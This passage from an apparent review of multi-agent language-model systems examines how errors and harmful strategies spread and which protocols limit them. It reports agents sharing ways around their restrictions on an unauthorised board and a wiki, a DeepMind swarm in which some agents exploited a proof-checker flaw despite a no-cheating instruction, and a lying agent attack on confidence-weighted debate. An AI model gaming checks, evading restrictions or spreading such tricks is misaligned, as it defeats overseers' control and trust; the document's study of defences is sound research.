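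The samples are small, with one attempt per task, so a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of harm of up to about 14%. The harmful histories were artificial, since a model with weakened safeguards wrote them in response to malicious requests. The results show that agents may continue harmful work, but not how often they would start it themselves.

Wu and colleagues state that their results don't demonstrate an autonomous cascade. Each test covered only one handoff. In a separate test, they found that two supposedly independent software containers could exchange data over a shared network, but the test used no language model and the researchers supplied the address.

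Their model nevertheless explains how rare deviations could become a common problem. If each of M independent decisions has a small probability p of starting a harmful strategy, the chance of at least one start is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each decision independently has a probability p = 0.001 of starting the strategy, the chance of at least one start in 1,000 decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^1000, or about 63%. Whether the strategy then spreads depends on d, the number of agents each affected agent reaches before it recovers, and q, the probability that each of them adopts it. If dq is 0.5, one start leads to an average of two affected agents, including the first. If dq is above 1, one start can grow into a large outbreak. Wu and colleagues caution that shared prompts and model versions can make starts cluster, so the formula for independent decisions is only a baseline.

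Real incidents prompted this work. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board with about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents may have learned of the board from one another, found it separately, or received the same information with their tasks. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes another episode in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

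Google DeepMind's paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes the clearest case of spread. According to Clark, 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems and had been told not to cheat. They could send messages and read every successful solution in a shared library. After about an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems correctly, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The method for exploiting it spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

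Only 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that hesitated first. Another 24% refused and protested, so most of the agents that knew about the trick objected to it. The other 62% never noticed it because the problems ran out so quickly, and we can't tell what they would have done with more time. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* also stresses that this was a case study and that the researchers didn't set out to test cheating.

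Some agents had reasons that resemble those behind honest errors. They saw false proofs pass the check and enter the library, and concluded that the ban was a bluff. Others gave in to competition, because a problem disappeared from the pool as soon as anyone solved it, which wasted other agents' honest work on it. An agent that adopts a wrong answer in a debate usually has no such incentive.

The objectors reported the flaw, warned others and proposed repairs, and one stopped working in protest, but the cheating continued. Nobody monitored the channel for complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

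## Which protocols limit the spread, and what do they guarantee?

None of the protocols discussed here guarantees that a group of agents will reach the right answer. Some help the agents agree, and others help an agent that already has the right answer keep it. Each relies on an assumption that an honest mistake can violate.

### Giving confident agents more weight

If some agents are more reliable than others, their answers should count for more. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use confidence to identify those agents. Each agent has a confidence between 0 and 1 and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour (an agent whose messages it reads). The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and considers the number of supporters only in a tie.

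Zheng and colleagues report that a protocol that uses the agents' confidence works with six of seven agents malicious, although the bound n ≥ 3f + 1, for n agents of which f are faulty, allows only two. In one version the agents state their own confidence, and in the other a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations. On ten school mathematics problems, with every agent reading every other, the first version raised the agents' average accuracy from 70% to 90%, and the second raised it from 14% to 100%.

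These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst case and doesn't rule out success against milder faults. The "malicious" agents here were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. They followed the protocol and gave up their answers when a peer was more confident, which a real attacker wouldn't do. Where average accuracy started at 70%, the six weaker agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. The experiment also used questions chosen to suit the stronger model. With only one honest agent, agreement among the honest agents is trivial. The experiment measured accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

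The rule is fragile. Suppose six agents say the tank takes 12 minutes to fill, with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh says 16 minutes with a confidence of 1.0. All six switch to 16, whether the seventh is lying or honestly overconfident. On ten safety questions where no agent lied about its confidence, the version with stated confidence raised average accuracy only from 26% to 30% in a fully connected group, and lowered it in three of the seven network layouts.

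Lee and colleagues tested what happens when one agent lies. The lying agent always claimed a confidence of 1.0 and sent an answer that a weaker model had written for a different question. On 30 commonsense questions, the average accuracy of the seven agents fell from 69.0% to 14.3% in a fully connected group. In a network with fewer connections, it fell to 37.1%. The test covered only stated confidence. An attacker couldn't fool the classifier just by writing "1.0", but using the classifier requires access to every model's internal activations.

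### Letting the receiver judge the answer

The protocol that Lee and colleagues propose instead ignores what the sender says about its own reliability. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of unreliable neighbours that a reliable agent may have. The agents then go through these steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
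3. It scores every answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself before judging the proposed answer.
4. Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, writes a new answer and scores that. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with high scores, but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

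Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose F is 1 and agent A has the right answer, 12 minutes, which it scores at 0.9. It scores one peer's answer of 16 minutes at 0.2 and another's answer of 15 minutes at 0.4. It discards the 16 but still reads the 15, with the low score next to it. If agent A instead finds the argument for 16 convincing and scores it at 0.95, the filter can't remove that answer, because it only removes answers that scored lower than the agent's own. The filter therefore stops errors that the receiver can recognise but lets through the ones most likely to persuade it.

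#### What the network has to look like

The protocol also needs enough connections, because an agent with F neighbours or fewer could discard everything it receives. The network must be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. For example, seven agents that all read one another satisfy this condition for F = 3, because the smaller group has at most three members, and each member has at least four neighbours outside the group.

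A classical agreement protocol would need ten agents to tolerate three faults, but it also guarantees more. Lee and colleagues prove two weaker properties. Filtering never cuts the network into isolated parts, and an agent keeps only answers that it scored at least as high as its lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. Neither property guarantees that the scores are right, and the second holds only when the agent doing the scoring is reliable, although the paper states it for every agent. A weak agent that scores its own answer 0.2 will keep a bad answer it scored 0.3, even if it scored every reliable agent's answer 0.8.

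#### Results and costs

The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after six rounds, in fully connected groups. The first four rows have one lying agent and two weak ones, and the last has three lying agents.

| Questions | Strong model | Stated confidence | Receiver's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 commonsense | GPT-5 | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 |
| 100 mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 |
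| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 58.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 | 57.1 → 5.7 | 57.1 → 53.3 |

The receiver's scores clearly limit the damage from a lying agent, but they don't always make the conversation worthwhile. In the last row, the four GPT-5.6 agents answered every problem correctly before communicating, so a majority of the seven first answers would always have been right. After six rounds of scoring and filtering, the majority was right 93.3% of the time.

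The protocol can also hold back correct information. On the 100 mathematics problems, the two weak agents improved from 26% to 34%. Under the older protocol, which filters nothing, they improved from 23% to 49%, but the strong agents fell from 81% to 50%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

With n agents and T rounds, the protocol needs n(1 + 2T) model calls. For seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

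### Agreeing on a number

Language-model agents can fail to agree even when every answer is acceptable and nobody is trying to disrupt them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. The agents proposed numbers with reasons, read one another's proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

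Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a malicious agent ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents seldom settled on an invalid result. Both models are small by current standards, and the larger one did much better, so newer models may reach agreement easily.

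Warning agents that some of them might be malicious made agreement less common, even though all the agents were honest in both conditions. Qwen3-14B agents agreed in 59.1% of runs with the warning, compared with 75.4% when the prompt said that everyone was honest.

Anand and Pappas used a similar game to test trimming, in which ordinary software removes the f highest and f lowest proposals before an agent sees them. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and two malicious ones propose 0 and 50. With f = 2, the software removes 0, 20, 26 and 50, and the agent sees 22, 23 and 25. As long as at most f agents are malicious, every remaining number is within the range of the honest proposals.

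Without trimming, the agents agreed in 60% of trials with no malicious agents, 30% with two and 20% with four. With trimming and f set to 6, they agreed in every trial. The gain with no malicious agents matters most for benign groups. Trimming probably helped there because it left the agents a narrower range of numbers to choose from. In a second, less connected network, the agents agreed in most runs without trimming, and trimming added little.

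However, the classical proof doesn't apply to these agents, because it assumes that participants compute a fixed average of the remaining numbers. A language model can read 22, 23 and 25 and still propose 40. The near-perfect agreement is an experimental result with one small model. Anand and Pappas also point out that a cleverer attacker could propose values inside the honest range, which trimming wouldn't remove.

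#### Why trimming doesn't work for facts

Trimming suits this game because the numbers have an order and any number in the middle is acceptable. Factual questions often have neither property. For example, multiple-choice options and explanations of why a program crashed have no highest or lowest value to trim.

Even when the answers are numbers, the right one may be the highest or lowest. Suppose seven agents calculate the filling time of the tank as 12, 16, 16, 16, 16, 17 and 20 minutes, and only the agent that answered 12 accounted for the water already in the tank. Removing the two lowest and two highest answers leaves 16, 16 and 16. A vote would also have chosen 16, but trimming does more harm because it prevents the other agents from reading the correct calculation. Averaging is no better, since the average of 12 and 16 is 14, which is also wrong and which no agent calculated.

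Trimming may still work for estimates, such as sensor readings or forecasts, if some agents' estimates are too high and others' are too low. It can't help when a common cause makes them all err in the same direction.

### A warning and a verifier

The simplest remedy for false information from outside the group is a one-sentence warning in the prompt. Becker and colleagues told the agents that the extra information they received might be unreliable, and repeated their three-agent debates with false passages, true passages and no passage.

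When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy for every combination of model and task except Llama-3.3 on the trivia questions (eight of nine). The gain was up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker's answer decided. When only one agent had read the passage, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on the commonsense sentences and, for GPT-OSS, on the moral questions. In the other cases, the two agents that had not read it were already deciding the outcome.

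The warning didn't measurably block correct information. When the passage was true or absent and the agents voted, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and no change was statistically significant. But with only 98 to 148 questions per task, the test could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

This warning did little harm, while the one about malicious agents made agreement harder. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the warnings' different targets may also explain the result, since an agent can doubt a document and still cooperate with its peers. The warning about documents works only when a designer can tell agents which text came from outside, so it doesn't apply to the tank example, where the mistake came from agent B's own calculation.

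Becker and colleagues also added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. This took one extra model response per debate. With one misinformed agent, the verifier changed 2% to 25% of the final answers, but it never raised accuracy, and on the moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3 and 8 for GLM-4.7. The researchers suggest that the list came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions. Timing can't fully explain the result, because the verifier still changed up to a quarter of the answers. It seems to have pushed agents away from right answers at least as often as from wrong ones.

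### Tracking every claim

Xie and colleagues check claims earlier, whenever one agent sends a message to another. Their software sits between the agents and keeps a record of which claims it has confirmed and where they came from. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with that record.

The software passes on a claim that follows from the confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts them, the software returns the message to its sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest of the message. Most new claims will neither follow from the confirmed claims nor contradict them, and the designer can choose among three settings for handling these. The fast setting passes them on labeled as uncertain. The balanced setting checks them against outside evidence only when they come from an influential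 agent, such as a coordinator, and the strict setting checks them all.

The researchers planted one false claim per run in three multi-agent frameworks and counted how often it stayed out of the final product.

| Defence | Claim kept out | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 101 | 13,212 |
| Fast | 89% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Balanced | 93% | 179 | 30,947 |
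| Strict | 94% | 215 | 56,314 |

The baseline, which asked agents to review their own messages, seems to have added almost no protection. It kept the claim out in 32% of runs, about the same as the average for the same frameworks in separate attack tests with no defence.

The jump from 32% to 89% comes mainly from claims worded to deceive. Two thirds of the planted claims appealed to a false authority or warned of a security threat that didn't exist. The other third were plain false statements, which are more like honest mistakes. The frameworks kept out about 90% of these without a defence, and 97% or 98% with the software. This gain is far smaller but still worthwhile, since it removes at least two thirds of the remaining failures.

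Detecting a false claim does little good unless the software also blocks it. When the researchers turned off the blocking and kept everything else, only 3.1% of false claims stayed out of the final product, about the same as with no defence in that test (2.2%). Without the comparison and checking steps, the figure was 14.4%, and without splitting messages into claims, it was 40.0%.

The success measure doesn't show whether the software also blocks true claims, because software that deleted every message would score 100%. It may block some, since the small model that compares claims was right on only 71.2% of a set that people had labelled. An error in the record could do more damage, because once the software has confirmed a false claim, it treats a true claim that contradicts it as the mistake and sends the true claim back for a rewrite. The strict setting makes this less likely, but it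 relies partly on GPT-4o-mini, which may make the same error as the agents it checks.

### More variety and better confidence

The remaining remedies change the debate itself. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Choi and colleagues' theorem that agents that only count answers don't become more accurate on average. It proposes changing both the answers that enter the debate and how the agents weigh them.

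For the first change, a model produces ten answers and the software selects five with as many different conclusions as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% in groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents, and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen increase looks surprisingly high. The selection added only 0.16 distinct answers per question on average, so nearly three quarters of the added answers would have to be right.

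Accuracy rose far less. Averaged over six benchmarks, debates that began with the selected answers beat a majority vote of five answers by about 0.7 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Llama. Having the right answer in the group isn't enough if the agents can't recognise it. The selection may also remove a right answer's majority, because if seven of the ten answers are right, only some of those seven enter the debate. The comparison also favours the new method, which started with ten answers while the vote used only five.

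The second change is to train the agents to state how sure they are, from 0 to 10, and to take the other agents' stated confidence into account. The training rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the agents weight each answer by its confidence, and right answers tend to have higher confidence, the expected belief in the right answer grows. Suppose half of the answers are right, with an average confidence of 8, and the other half are wrong, with an average of 4. The right answer receives two thirds of the new weight instead of half. If the wrong answers have the higher confidence, the same rule lowers the expected belief in the right answer.

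With both changes, the five-agent debates beat the vote by an average of 1.7 points with Qwen and 2.4 with Llama, and beat ordinary debate by 5.7 and 4.1. Some of this improvement comes from training in general. The gains over agents whose training rewarded only right final answers were 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama.

These debates filter nothing out, but an agent that is right and unsure will have less influence. The method also depends on the assumption that failed when an agent lied about its confidence. Training can make honest agents better at judging their own reliability on familiar questions, but it offers less protection when a question misleads all of them into being sure of the same wrong answer.

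### Training a model to debate

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model on the situation it will face in a debate. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The software picks two of them, either at random or to represent the two most common answers, and the model reads both and writes four or eight new solutions. In both stages, the model receives a reward of +1 for each correct solution and −1 for each wrong one.

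The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it favours neither keeping an answer nor changing it. A random pair may also contain two right answers, so training can include confirming a correct result. When the two answers differ, the software shuffles their order so that the model can't learn to choose the first.

To explain why this should help, Liu and colleagues add one term to the model of Choi and colleagues. Besides counting its peers' answers, an agent now also adds some weight of its own after judging their arguments. Let p be its belief in the right answer, A the total weight behind its beliefs and C the weight it adds per round. If δ measures how much more its judgement favours the right answer than its present belief does, then the expected belief after one round is

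p + δ / (A + C).

If δ is zero, debate doesn't help on average, as in the original theorem. If δ is positive, the belief improves, but by less each round because A keeps growing. With A = 10, C = 6 and a constant δ of 0.3, the belief rises by 1.9 points in the first round, 1.4 in the second and 1.1 in the third. The agents' answers also become more alike, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors. The researchers use these two effects to explain why debates often peak early and then decline, which is a good reason to keep debates short.

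The tests used competition mathematics, with five agents and one round of debate. For three Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, agents trained with the method debated better than agents trained the usual way, only to solve problems alone. But the new training also made the models better at working alone, so part of the improvement after debate may come from better first answers. A fair measure of debating skill is how much the group's final accuracy exceeds the accuracy of its vote before the debate.

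Almost all the extra computation happens in training, where the model writes 50% to 100% more solutions. Running a debate afterwards takes about as much computation as usual. The method needs problems whose answers software can check, so it suits mathematics better than summarizing a meeting. It also skips problems on which all eight first solutions are wrong, so the model isn't trained on errors that all its copies share.

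### Agreement, accuracy or independence

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighting by confidence | Accuracy | Confidence that matches correctness |
| Scoring by the receiver | The accuracy of strong agents | Agents that recognise a right answer |
| Trimming extreme values | Agreement | A scale on which any middle value is acceptable |
| Warning about outside text | Accuracy | Knowing which text came from outside |
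| Tracking claims | The accuracy of the final product | A correct record of confirmed claims |
| Selecting varied first answers | Variety before the debate | Agents that recognise a right answer |
| Training for debate | Accuracy | Practice problems with checkable answers |

None of these remedies keeps the agents independent once they start to talk. Selecting varied answers, for example, only delays the loss of independence until the first exchange. Some remedies may even make the agents more alike. If seven copies of a model score one another's answers, a mistake that seems plausible to one will probably seem plausible to the others, so they will give it high scores and keep it.

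A designer can preserve some of that evidence with little extra work by saving every agent's first answer. If seven agents agree at the end but were split four to three at the start, a person can investigate why three of them changed their answers.
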